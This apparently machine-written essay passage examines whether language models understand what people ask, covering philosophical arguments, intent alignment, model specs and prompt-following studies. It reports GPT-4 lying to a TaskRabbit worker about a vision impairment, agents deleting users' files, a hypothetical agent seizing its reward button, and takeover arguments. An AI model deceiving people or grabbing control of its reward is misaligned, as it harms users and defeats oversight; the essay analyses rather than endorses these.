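Defenders of the argument can fairly answer that hardly anyone now uses a model trained on form alone. Developers also train models on people's preferences, checkable tasks and pictures paired with text. Bender and Koller allowed that such data could teach meaning, to the extent that the data represent speakers' intents. They also conceded that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs, but they thought a learner could use these only if its developer had equipped it to recognise them.

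This answer preserves the principle but makes it less relevant. If feedback and pictures supply the missing half of each pair, the octopus argument does not show that an agent in 2026 lacks anything. To maintain that it does, its defenders need a further argument for why feedback and pictures don't supply that half.

One of Bender and Koller's predictions is still open. They expect O's use of language to "eventually diverge" from that of someone who knows what the words refer to. They give no date, and a more sensitive test might always reveal a divergence, so no run of successes can refute the prediction. They also discuss a result that would seem to contradict them, in which systems trained on unpaired texts in two languages translate as well as systems trained on paired translations. They say they might then conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. A defender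 of their view could respond to any success in the same way.

If one sets behaviour aside, the remaining claim is that giving the right replies is different from understanding. The philosopher John Searle argued for this in 1980 with his Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules in books. Searle grants that the answers are perfect but denies that anyone in the room understands them. Someone who takes this position can keep the difference view whatever models do. But they can no longer use it to explain why an agent deleted the contracts, because a hearer with no understanding could equally well have left them alone.

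### Whether a model means anything by its answers

A different argument starts from what a speaker is doing when he answers a question. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering program built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Bob knows that a person asked the question, that she will hear his reply and that it will affect her beliefs. After many years together, he also has a good idea of what she wants to know. All of this shapes the intention behind his answer.

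BOT, by contrast, relies on a language model that only continues text, so its developers put Alice's question after a hidden script in which a user talks to a clever AI agent, and the model supplies the agent's next line. On Shanahan's account, Alice is really asking the model which words would probably follow in text of that kind. The rest of the program only manages turn-taking, and he finds nothing there that could count as an intention. He concludes that BOT has no communicative intent and does not understand what Alice wants to know.

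The conclusion about BOT's own intent has little to do with whether it understands what a prompt asks for, because an eavesdropper can work out exactly what Alice wants to know without meaning to tell her anything. The conclusion about what Alice wants is relevant, but it does not follow from a description of BOT's task. Predicting the next line of a dialogue may require working out what the writer of the last line wanted. Shanahan considers a similar possibility for belief. He replies that whatever mechanisms emerge inside the model cannot be sensitive to truth, because the model has no access to a reality against which to check its words. That is a good reason to doubt that BOT knows where Burundi is, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can tell a geography question from a request for a travel itinerary, since much of the evidence for what Alice wants is in what she typed.

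Even the claim that language models lack intentions is open to challenge. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a safety test in which GPT-4 used TaskRabbit, a site for hiring freelance workers, to ask a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason privately, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. People had set the overall goal, but the deception emerged as the model pursued it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* treats this as a limited analogue of a communicative intention. The excuse also suited the worker's question, so the case is also evidence about whether models can recognise what someone is asking.

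Shanahan doubts that training on feedback or pictures is enough to give a model what BOT lacks. He says that a model trained on people's preferences still predicts likely words, but now the likely words are ones that users and raters would approve of. This may make little difference to whether the model has beliefs, but it greatly affects how the model responds to prompts, because what users would approve of is usually close to what they wanted. He argues that most models trained on pictures learn only a correlation between images and words, so a model that reports a dog may be responding to the kennel. He is nearly as cautious about robots. In SayCan, a 2022 system, a language model proposed steps for a robot clearing up a spill, such as finding a sponge, while another component judged which steps were feasible. The language model had still learned from text alone, not by talking to people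 while doing things with them.

Shanahan later explained, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), that he had never meant to dismiss models as mere predictors. When he says that models lack beliefs, he means that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for them, even where it would be for a person who said the same thing. He thinks the word belongs to situations in which someone finds something out, such as by walking over to a pot to see whether it is full of water. He also thinks the word needs less caution as systems gain images, tools and bodies.

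The manager's agent does much better than BOT by that standard, because it can list the folder, open a file and check the date on a contract before doing anything. Bender and Koller themselves count computer file systems among the things outside language that an intent can be about. Like a colleague who works from home, the agent cannot walk down the corridor and find out that the lawyers need the contracts.

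### Understanding as part of a shared life

Some people think that understanding others depends on living as they do, and access to the files would not satisfy them. They draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which includes an example much like a missed prompt. Someone says "Shew the children a game", and the hearer teaches them to gamble with dice. The speaker protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order.

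It seems that the speaker may have had no thought about dice for the hearer to recover, just as the manager had no thought about the contracts, and yet dice were wrong. On this reading, they were wrong because of the way people bring up children, which speaker and hearer normally both take for granted. The example is awkward for Bender and Koller too, since their pairs require a definite intent for the hearer to find.

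Further instructions cannot replace this background, because the hearer also has to take each of them in some way. Wittgenstein writes that reasons for taking an instruction one way run out, and that he is then inclined to say "This is simply what I do." People manage because they mostly go on in the same way. They also have to agree in many of their judgments as well as in their definitions. What people call measuring, for example, depends partly on getting fairly constant results. They also have to divide up the world in similar ways. Wittgenstein imagines people who have a word for a rectangle that is half red and half green but no words for the separate colours. An English speaker might talk to them about such rectangles for some time before either side noticed the difference. He also says that an explorer interprets an unknown language by reference to "the common behaviour of mankind",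 and that we could not understand a lion if it could talk.

Philosophers who apply this argument to language models point out that a model has never been hungry, brought up a child or feared for its job. It has learned from many examples to respond as people do, but it lacks the needs and reactions that make one way of continuing from those examples seem natural to people. It might therefore match people on every example so far and respond differently to the next. The argument applies both to having intentions and to recognising them. If it is right, models should sometimes go wrong where all people agree, and experiments on shared interpretive biases can test for this.

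Wittgenstein's text supports this argument less than people who use it sometimes suggest. The phrase usually attached to the argument, "form of life", occurs only three times in the book, as Peter Hacker notes. The passage just before the remark about the lion describes travellers who have mastered the language of a strange country and still do not understand its people, so human beings can also fail to understand each other in this way. Wittgenstein also describes using "expressions of agreement, rejection, expectation, encouragement" to teach someone to continue a pattern, which is similar to how developers train a model on people's preferences.

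Wittgenstein's followers disagree about language models. According to Beran's *Alone Together*, Gubelmann thinks that models still fall short of understanding but sees no inherent obstacle to their mastering language, because mastery consists in use. Bender and Koller object to this reading of Wittgenstein because they take "use" to mean people conveying intents to other people in the world, not the distribution of words in a body of text. An agent that answers mail and edits files at people's request takes part in some human practices, but it is hard to say whether it takes part in enough of them, because nobody has specified how many are needed.

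### Understanding without a shared language

In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986), Donald Davidson denies that speaker and hearer need to share a language beforehand. He starts from malapropisms such as the one in his title, which Mrs Malaprop, a character in a Sheridan play, uses to mean "a nice arrangement of epithets". People usually understand such remarks easily, though no dictionary gives the words that meaning.

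Suppose the manager writes "archive the absolute files". Before reading the message, her colleague is prepared to interpret her in a certain way, which Davidson calls a prior theory. In that theory, "absolute" does not mean "obsolete". The colleague sees that the ordinary reading makes little sense, notices that the two words sound alike and forms a passing theory, which is the interpretation he uses on this occasion. The manager's passing theory is the one she intends him to use, and he understands her if the two passing theories coincide.

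A passing theory may last for a single sentence, so nobody could have learned it in advance. People do bring prior theories to a conversation, but these need not match. Davidson concludes that "there is no such thing as a language", if a language is the shared body of learned conventions that many philosophers and linguists have supposed it to be.

If Davidson is right, a model's unusual training does not disqualify it as a hearer. He says that people's own starting points usually differ as much as the ways they learned to speak. Understanding depends on whether speaker and hearer converge, which the manager can judge partly from what the agent archives. This fits his wider approach, which *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as working out a system's beliefs, desires and meanings from its behaviour alone. That approach leaves little room for understanding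 that never shows in a hearer's behaviour.

Lepore and Ludwig recount that the philosopher Michael Dummett protested that Davidson's conclusion, if correct, would undercut Davidson's own programme in the philosophy of language. The argument also gives models only limited support, because Davidson assumes a hearer who already has mature concepts and is used to communicating. He writes that hearers reach passing theories by "wit, luck, and wisdom", together with their vocabulary and their knowledge of how people get a point across. This erases the boundary between knowing a language and knowing one's way around the world. Someone who holds the difference view can accept all of this and reply that models do not know their way around the world. But that kind of knowledge comes in degrees, so the difference would also be one of degree, unless models can never acquire some part of it.

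Convergence also depends on the speaker, who has to judge how the hearer is likely to take her words. The manager has spent years learning to do this with colleagues and much less time with agents, so some failures to converge will happen because she misjudges how an agent will take her words.

### From unlike minds to dangerous misreadings

If models sometimes interpret requests as no person would, the results could be dangerous. The most prominent argument of this type concerns what AI systems want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make it in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, set out its steps in a December 2025 talk. The argument is that current methods will produce AI systems with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training, that the world these systems most want will be worthless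 by human standards, and that superintelligent systems will be able to take over and get what they most want. The conclusion is that if people build superintelligence by anything like current methods, it will create such a world.

One can make a similar argument about misreading. Training rewards a model for interpretations that suit people on the training examples. A mind unlike ours could reach those interpretations by a method that gives the same results as ours only on similar examples. On other requests it would do something nobody intended, even if it was sincerely trying to help, and the harm would grow with its control over files, money or machinery.

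Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems will have alien motives, but he is not sure. One reason for doubt is that models learn from human writing, so human concepts are available to shape their motives, whereas natural selection worked on creatures that had no concept of genetic fitness to aim at. His main objection is that alien motives do not by themselves imply catastrophe. Calling a system alien roughly means that it will behave strangely on some inputs unlike those in its training. The argument also requires the strange behavior to occur on the inputs that matter and to be catastrophic. Image classifiers are clearly alien in some sense, since they can label a doctored picture of a gorilla a school bus when any person would still see a gorilla, but that alone does not make them dangerous.

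The argument about misreading has the same gap. A model may well interpret some requests in ways that no person would, but this is dangerous only if people make those requests where the model can do serious harm before anyone stops it. Being similar doesn't guarantee safety either, since the captain and the controller at Tenerife were both human. Cases of agents deleting files show that a model can act faster than its user can intervene, although a careless person could have made some of the same mistakes.

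## The view that misunderstanding and not trying are separate failures

Suppose two agents each delete the manager's contracts. The first thought that "old files" included them and that she would be glad of the space. The second could have said, if asked, that she would want to keep them, but it deleted them because its training had rewarded it for freeing space. She loses the same files in both cases. On the third view, only the first agent misunderstood her, and only its failure is relevant to the argument between the continuity view and the difference view. The second agent has a different fault, which explaining her wishes would not correct.

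### The assistant who buys apples

Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, distinguished misunderstanding from not trying in 2018. He called an AI system A aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He has since used the narrower term "intent alignment", for instance in a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, because other people use "alignment" for almost everything involved in making AI turn out well.

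Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as he can to do what a person, H, wants. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, know too little about the world to foresee a side effect, or know too little about H to see that H would mind it. Christiano still calls him aligned, because the word describes the assistant's motives, not his knowledge or ability. Learning more about H would make him a better assistant without making him more aligned.

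In Christiano's example, A believes that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, when H really prefers oranges. Whether A is trying to do what H wants depends on how one reads the phrase, and philosophers have names for the two readings:

- De dicto: A tries to make it true that A does whatever H wants.
- De re: there is some particular thing that H wants, and A tries to do that thing.

The apple buyer is trying to do what H wants de dicto, because he is shopping to please H. He is not trying to do what H wants de re, because H wants oranges and he isn't trying to buy any. Christiano's definition uses the de dicto reading. An assistant could also meet only the de re reading. If a greengrocer secretly paid the assistant to buy oranges, H would get the right fruit from someone who wasn't trying to please H.

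The manager's files allow the same combinations:

| What the agent is trying to do | The result suits her | The result does not suit her |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever she wants | It deletes the duplicates, rightly thinking she has no use for them | It deletes the contracts, wrongly thinking she has no use for them |
| Free as much space as possible | It deletes the duplicates, which happen to be the largest files | It deletes the contracts, which happen to be the largest files |

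An honest misunderstanding counts as a failure of competence because information is enough to fix it. The apple buyer was already trying to please H, and he will buy oranges once he learns that H prefers them. Christiano adds that an aligned assistant would also try to please H when deciding whether to ask about the fruit. The assistant would consider how much the choice matters to H, how sure it is of its guess and how annoying the question would be. It could misjudge whether to ask and still be trying to please H.

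Critics worry that this division makes understanding seem less important than trying. An assistant who is trying to help could still do enormous damage if he misunderstands what people value or gives them more power than they can use wisely. Christiano agrees that a definition shouldn't settle which problem deserves more work, but he thinks the problems are different enough to study separately.

### Errors too large to count as trying

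The definition has trouble with very large mistakes. Some researchers have tried to build systems that infer what people want from what they do. Such a system needs assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their wishes, and those assumptions may be wrong. If it assumed that the manager always acts as she would like to, it might conclude from her neglected folder that she enjoys having old files, and create more of them. One could equally say that it is trying to please her but is mistaken about her tastes, or that it is pursuing something that has nothing to do with her.

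A critic of Christiano's definition took this further, arguing that a programmer could put a symbol into a system, declare that it stands for whatever the user truly wants, and have the system pursue its best guess at what the symbol refers to. A system built this way would always be trying to do what the user wants, so one could describe even horrible behaviour as an innocent error about the symbol.

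In one exchange, Christiano discussed an AI that serves its user well in most respects but fails to realise that the user would object to its running simulations detailed enough to suffer. He considers this AI aligned because it is trying to do what the user wants, even though it has made a moral error. He contrasts it with an AI that plots to kill everyone and keeps the plan secret because it knows the user doesn't want this. He accepts that an aligned AI could in principle kill everyone by mistake while trying to help, and thinks any sensible definition of alignment will have this consequence.

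Christiano had no sharper definition to offer and pointed out that nobody else did either. No AI will know everything that bears on people's preferences, so anyone who talks about aligned AI must be tolerating some errors, and there may be no exact point at which errors stop being tolerable. His critic suggested measuring alignment by how much of the best achievable outcome a system would bring about with unlimited computing power. Christiano replied that unlimited computing power would also remove the errors that come from a poor understanding of people, which matter a great deal in practice.

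Secrecy is a useful sign, since a system that hides something from its user must have some idea that the user would mind. But the system with the symbol hides nothing, so Christiano's contrast does not cover it. The system's response to correction may be a better test. If the manager says "stop making copies" and the agent stops, its odd theory about her was a mistake, however large. If it keeps making copies and takes her words as a sign that she loves old files too much to admit it, there is little reason to keep saying that it is trying to do what she wants. Christiano does not propose this test, but it fits his remark that an aligned assistant also tries to clarify what H prefers.

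### Whether an AI system tries to do anything

The third view also seems to assume that an AI system has beliefs that can be told apart from its desires. Filan raised this with Christiano in the 2021 interview, citing David Hume's idea that desires move people to act and beliefs only guide how they do it. Training adjusts the numbers that make up a neural network until the network behaves well, and nothing guarantees that the result divides into beliefs and desires as Hume described.

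Christiano agrees that "intent" is a shorthand that will probably not fit real systems cleanly. He imagines a network with many parts that could be described as beliefs and many that could be described as pursuing something, with no overall coherence, and he suspects that human minds are much the same. He cares most that a system is not working towards something terrible. He argues that a robot army would not kill everyone by chance, because such a specific sequence of actions needs something to keep it on course, and he wants to rule out whatever that something is.

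He also described how an outside observer could look for signs that a system is optimising for a certain result. The observer starts out unable to tell which of two outputs would lead to that result. If learning which output the system chose makes the observer think that output is more likely to lead to the result, then from the observer's point of view the system is optimising for it.

The same reasoning applies to the manager's agent. Suppose that exactly one of two commands will do what the manager wants, and a technician watching the agent has no idea which. The agent's belief about which command she wants is correct with probability q. If the agent is trying to help, it runs the command it thinks she wants, so the technician should assign probability q to that command being correct. If it is trying to thwart her, it runs the other command, and the probability is 1 − q.

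| How often the agent is right about her wishes (q) | Technician's probability if it is helping | Technician's probability if it is thwarting her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

When the agent has no idea what she wants, a helper and a saboteur produce the same results, so observing them cannot tell them apart. The gap between their results is 2q − 1, so motives make more difference as understanding improves. This gives some support to the view that motive is the more urgent problem for very capable systems. Results alone are also poor evidence about today's agents, because a system that ignores her wishes leaves her at 0.5 however well it understands them, just as a clueless helper does. Telling these two apart requires checking both what the system understood and what it did on the same request, as some experiments on models now do.

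People also fail to try, as when employees neglect work they understand because it suits them. Christiano told Filan that the comparison between a misaligned AI system and a bad employee is "not that bad", and that the main difference is numbers, since there might one day be ten such employees for every human. If he is right, the third view removes some incidents from the debate about misunderstanding, but it does not show that they have no human counterpart.

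### A wish granted to the letter

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a device that doesn't understand people at all. The Outcome Pump is an imaginary time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The machine accepts only physical descriptions, so he can't tell it to save her and instead asks for a large distance between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes, blowing the building apart and throwing her body through the air, away from the centre.

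The machine has a regret button, and it rates any future in which the user presses the button as very bad. This should protect him from outcomes he would hate. But as he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him. That future scores well because he died without pressing it.

He could add that his mother must be alive, but she might then survive with terrible injuries. He could rule out injuries too, and there would still be other things he had not thought to mention. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if whatever grants it shares the values that led the person to make it. A neighbour who hears "get my mother out!" needs no list of exceptions. In Grice's terms, the machine acts on the literal meaning and cannot infer what the speaker meant.

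A chatbot does have such means. If someone asks a current model whether blowing up the building would be a good way to get the mother out, it will say no and usually raise objections the user hadn't thought of. Some critics therefore argue that the larger argument people used the essay to make has become weaker. For years, readers took the story to show how hard it is to write down what people want precisely enough for a machine to pursue it. Now a developer can ask a language model whether an outcome is good and get an answer much like a sensible person's. The critics say that one difficulty the story illustrates, specifying the goal, has turned out to be easier than it looked, not that the story itself is wrong.

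In a note added to the essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky denies ever claiming that a very intelligent AI would fail to understand what people meant. He separates the essay's narrow point, which concerns how complicated a thing one has to get inside the AI, from the larger argument it was meant to support. He says that even a perfect black box for judging outcomes wouldn't solve the hard part, because nobody knows how to make an AI aim at anything in particular. A developer can't attach a judgement directly to a system's motives, so the judgement has to reach the system through something physical, such as a person pressing a reward button. A system that investigates what controls the button may find that it can drug the person or build a robot to take over the button.

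The critics reply that developers can keep control of the supervision. Judging a proposed action is usually easier than thinking of one, and developers can use other software that has no aims of its own to help check a system's work. This is an argument about how training will go, and a story about a time machine cannot settle it. The critics have the better case on the smaller matter of describing what people want. In 2007 nobody had a program that could tell from the words "get my mother out" that the speaker wanted a rescue and not an explosion, and now anyone can use one. But a program that can tell the difference may still not act on it.

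### Knowing what someone meant and being moved by it

Pessimists sum up the danger by saying that the genie knows but does not care. They also compare the model to a captured alien whom people force to act in a play. She might deliver every line of an obedient servant perfectly, but the audience would learn nothing from her performance about what she plans to do after the show. In the same way, a model can write like a helpful assistant because it has learned how such assistants talk, and it can write like a villain if given a different prompt.

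Optimists answer that the alien had her own plans before anyone caught her, whereas a language model acquired all its tendencies from human writing and the training that followed. When a model responds to "I spilled something" with a plan to find a sponge, its understanding of what the speaker wants and its tendency to act on it come from the same examples. Optimists therefore think it would be strange if one were real and the other a performance.

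Neither comparison proves much. The optimists are right that we don't need to imagine a hidden actor behind the model's behavior, but training can still develop a model's understanding and its motivation unequally. A model that has read millions of apologies knows that people dislike losing their files. If its training on agent tasks rewarded it only when a program passed its tests, that training did nothing to make it act on this knowledge.

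Not caring can also, in a sense, begin as a misunderstanding. Suppose a developer wants an agent that respects users' files, but training produces one that frees space. The finished agent may be able to explain exactly what the developer meant. Yet the training process as a whole failed to capture that meaning when it formed the agent's aims, and the agent's understanding comes too late to change them. The two failures can therefore be separate in the agent but share a cause in its training.

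LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, describes where that earlier failure comes from. Developers train a system to do well on an objective function, a formula that scores its output. To train a program to label pictures, for example, they use a formula that measures how far its guesses are from the labels people gave to a set of examples. The developers want correct labels on pictures that nobody has labelled yet. The formula is a stand-in for that goal, but the program is trained only to do well on the formula.

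### Contracts with gaps

People who study contracts are familiar with stand-ins of this kind. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare an AI system's reward with an agreement between an employer and a worker. Economists call a contract incomplete when there are possible situations for which it doesn't state what the parties should do. Almost all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything, writing down what they do foresee takes time, and a court may be unable to check some of the things they care about most.

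Gaps in a contract matter because a worker may follow its incentives and neglect the rest of the job. If a school pays teachers by test results, the teachers have a reason to neglect whatever the tests leave out. Economists have shown that an employer who cannot measure an important part of a job may do better to offer weaker incentives for the parts she can measure. The same might be true when training an AI agent by rewarding it for passing tests.

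Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put most weight on what fills the gaps in instructions. In a standard AI safety example that they use, a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, and it knocks over a vase in its way because the reward doesn't mention vases. A person hired to carry boxes would walk round the vase, although their contract doesn't mention vases either. The law may make careless workers pay for what they break, and employers and workers both know that workers shouldn't smash things on the job. Courts, custom and shared norms supply terms that nobody wrote down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that researchers should try to build AI systems that can draw on these outside sources as people do.

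This outside structure shows the worker what the employer expects and gives the worker a reason to comply. These functions correspond to the two failures that the third view separates, misunderstanding and not trying. A language model can learn most of the expectations from text, but it has no wages or reputation to lose, so its developer has to use training to create a substitute for the worker's reason to comply.

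The worker in an economist's model usually understands what the employer wants but has conflicting interests. This comparison fits the agent that pursued free space better than the agent that sincerely believed the contracts were rubbish, because the second agent did not know enough about its particular manager.

### Whether alignment needs language

The manager can close a gap of that kind by talking to the agent. LaCroix makes the strong claim that "Linguistic communication is a necessary condition for robust value alignment."

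Part of the evidence comes from human parents, who produce agents of human-level intelligence they cannot fully control, yet mostly manage to pass on their norms and goals, largely by talking. LaCroix also draws on the economics of cheap talk, meaning messages that take no resources to send. Two people who want to meet can coordinate with a single word, but complicated goals need more than simple signals. Because people can combine words into new sentences, they can describe what they want as exactly as they like, including things neither of them has yet come across. The less two people have in common, the richer the language they need.

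LaCroix then gives two reasons for extending the claim to AI. The first is that alignment problems arise because one party has information the other lacks. The second is that a fixed objective function is rigid in much the same way as the handwritten rules of early AI, which failed in situations their programmers had not foreseen. Language could help with both problems in the example of the manager's folder. If the manager can only mark the agent's work as good or bad, the agent can't tell from a bad mark that its mistake was deleting the contracts. If she can say "Keep anything with a signature on it", the agent can identify the mistake and apply the instruction to files neither of them has opened.

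The human evidence does not show that language is necessary for aligning values. People who align complicated values use language to do so, but they also have bodies, families and a long childhood in common. Toddlers who can barely speak will pick up something an adult has dropped and hand it back, so some recognition of what others want comes before much language. LaCroix allows for doubts by also offering a weaker claim, that linguistic communication is highly valuable for aligning values, which is much easier to accept. Language is not sufficient either, since an embezzler and his employer may understand each other perfectly and still have conflicting aims.

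LaCroix and Christiano also mean different things by alignment. LaCroix counts a system as misaligned when it behaves in ways people did not intend, which includes discriminating against someone because of biased data. The apple buyer has probably failed by that definition, but he has not failed by Christiano's. Their views are closer on communication. Christiano says that if an assistant cannot recognise or communicate with H, it may make no sense to ask whether the assistant is aligned with H.

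### Rules that developers write for reading requests

The companies that build the best-known models publish documents describing how a model should interpret what people ask. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models must understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. The foundation of the new version is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", as quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

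Under this approach, a model should serve what people value and treat their instructions as usually the clearest signal of it. The wording is close to Christiano's de dicto reading. An instruction is evidence about what someone wants, and other evidence can occasionally outweigh it. A new part of the Spec on considering context carefully covers some of that other evidence, such as earlier conversations and stored memories. If the manager complained about duplicate drafts last week, an agent that remembers this should consider it when she asks for a clean-up.

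However, OpenAI wants its models to follow users only within limits. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers who build products on the models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct them within what the developers allow. An order of priority called the chain of command settles conflicts and also covers underspecified requests. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI expects an agent to fill in missing details while carefully controlling real-world side effects. For the manager's folder, that favours moving files to an archive over deleting them.

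Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models. It asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may well want several to choose from, so giving just one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want its content rewritten, so rewriting it would be too liberal. Claude should also consider the aim behind a request. A person who asks it to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them. If a request is truly ambiguous, Claude should ask for clarification. Claude, too, has to weigh the wishes of more than one party: Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models and the people who use them.

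Both companies want a hearer much like Grice's helper with the screws, who supplies what the job needs and no more. But a rule against reading too literally or too liberally helps only a hearer who can already tell roughly what counts as too literal or too liberal. Wittgenstein's remark about running out of reasons applies here, because each example a developer adds to explain the rule must itself be interpreted. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He finds OpenAI's revision solid and similar to the old version, but says that in many of the new examples several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases.

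Publishing a rule doesn't make a model follow it. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI concedes that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". An agent that departs from these rules may have misjudged what the user wanted, or it may have judged correctly and done something else. Its developer needs to know which, because better examples of how to read a request would help only with the misjudgement.

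## Whether people and models read the same instruction alike

Judging whether an agent misread a request requires some idea of how a person would have read it. A single message with no conversation before it is the easiest case to study, because a researcher can give a person and a model the same words. But an influential early experiment tested only models.

### A conclusion drawn without people

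In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested language models on natural language inference, the task of judging whether a second sentence follows from a first. They placed the sentences in more than 30 prompts. Some prompts asked the right question, such as whether the second sentence could be inferred from the first. Misleading prompts asked for something else, such as whether the first sentence was sports news. Irrelevant prompts put an unrelated remark between the sentences, such as that boiling bonito flakes for more than a few seconds makes stock too strong. A few prompts added no words to the sentences.

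In most trials the models also had between 4 and 256 worked examples to learn from. However many they had, they learned as fast when the prompt was an irrelevant remark as when it was a proper question. GPT-3, the largest model, did about as well with misleading prompts as with proper ones. T0, a smaller model trained to follow instructions, did as well when the misleading prompt asked about paraphrase but worse when it asked about sports. Only T0++, a version trained on more datasets, had scores that differed measurably between the types of prompt, and it still did surprisingly well with the bad ones.

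Webson and Pavlick reasoned that a person who understands an instruction will do better with a good one than with a misleading one, an irrelevant one or none. Most of the models did not follow this pattern, so they found little evidence that models use instructions as people do. But they only assumed that people follow it, and that assumption is doubtful when there are worked examples. For example, a new clerk who gets a badly titled form and 30 correctly completed copies will follow the copies.

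### The same items for people

Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, using 194 items that each contained two sentences. Sixty items added a proper question, 60 an irrelevant remark and 50 a misleading instruction, while 24 added nothing. Each participant answered yes or no to one item without feedback, so nobody could work out the task from earlier items. The researchers collected 597 responses online and excluded 93 participants who had finished suspiciously fast.

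Each misleading item uses a pair of sentences for which the two possible tasks have opposite answers. In one item, the first sentence says that a male rabbit is called a "buck" and a female a "doe", and the second says that a female is called a "buck". Participants are asked whether the two sentences have lots of similar words. They do, so a participant who follows the instruction answers "yes". A participant who instead judges whether the second sentence follows from the first answers "no". Because the two tasks have different answers, the response indicates which one the participant was doing.

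When the prompt was an irrelevant remark, people mostly ignored it and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. With a complaint about inflections in English as the prompt, people scored 0.79 on this inference task, compared with 0.83 for T0++ and Flan-T5, 0.75 for GPT-4 and 0.67 for GPT-3.5. People therefore also did well with an irrelevant prompt, although doing so had counted as a sign that models do not read as people do.

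People and models did respond differently to misleading prompts. When the prompt asked whether the sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question and scored 0 on inference. Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.6, while T0++ and GPT-4 gave the inference answer every time and scored 1. Across all the misleading prompts, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern, though it varied a good deal between prompts.

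The 2021 paper was therefore half right, but finding out which half required testing people. Any claim that models read an instruction differently from people needs this kind of control. Even with it, the result on misleading prompts doesn't show whether the models misread the instruction or simply defaulted to inference. Flan-T5 had been trained on inference, so a pair of sentences might have been enough to trigger it. T0++ had not, yet it did the same. Webson and colleagues also acknowledge that inference may be an unusually natural task to perform on two sentences, which could explain why people did it when the prompt gave them no other task.

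People did not all read the instructions alike either. In a small pilot, students worked through 32 items under one instruction. In one version, they judged whether the second sentence was grammatical, and it always was. Students who got no feedback kept answering "yes" and began to doubt the question. One decided that "maybe grammar also encompasses the validity of the statement". Grice thought hearers reason in much the same way. Asking 32 times for an obvious "yes" would be pointless, so the student looked for another meaning in the question.

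### Whether newer models still fall back on habit

The models in both studies are now several generations old. In July 2026, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, ran a related test on five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They told the models to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, to report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to double the answer to an arithmetic problem. A model that cannot solve a problem might seem to obey by accident, so they counted only the questions it got right under the ordinary instruction:

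failure rate = P(usual answer under the odd instruction | correct answer under the ordinary one)

The smallest model failed 96 percent of the time on a school reading test, and 80 and 71 percent of the time on two sets of science questions. The largest failed 4, 0.5 and 1.4 percent of the time on the same tests. Larger models generally failed less often, but on one set of arithmetic problems the 27-billion-parameter model gave the undoubled answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter one.

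These figures suggest that ignoring a plain but unusual instruction is mostly a weakness of small models. They do not show how large models compare with people, because Farajidizaji and Raina did not test any people. A person told to double every answer would presumably forget sometimes.

Larger models had more trouble with *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a set of 1,012 questions whose instructions run against what models usually learn in training, such as writing code without comments or answering wrongly on purpose. On the English half, OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent and GPT-5 scored 74, both at high reasoning effort, while two Qwen3 models that answer without reasoning first scored 30 and 40. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero on the questions that asked for wrong answers. The model almost certainly recognised the words, but its developers had presumably rewarded correct answers so consistently that the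 instruction had no effect.

By November 2026, *MultiVerse* (2026) had reported that GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1 percent of the instructions about when to ask the user and when to proceed on an assumption. Across all the models tested, this was one of the three kinds of instruction that caused the most trouble, along with instructions on content and formatting and instructions on which procedures to follow. The rates are not typical of everyday use, because for part of the benchmark annotators added instructions until a reference model failed.

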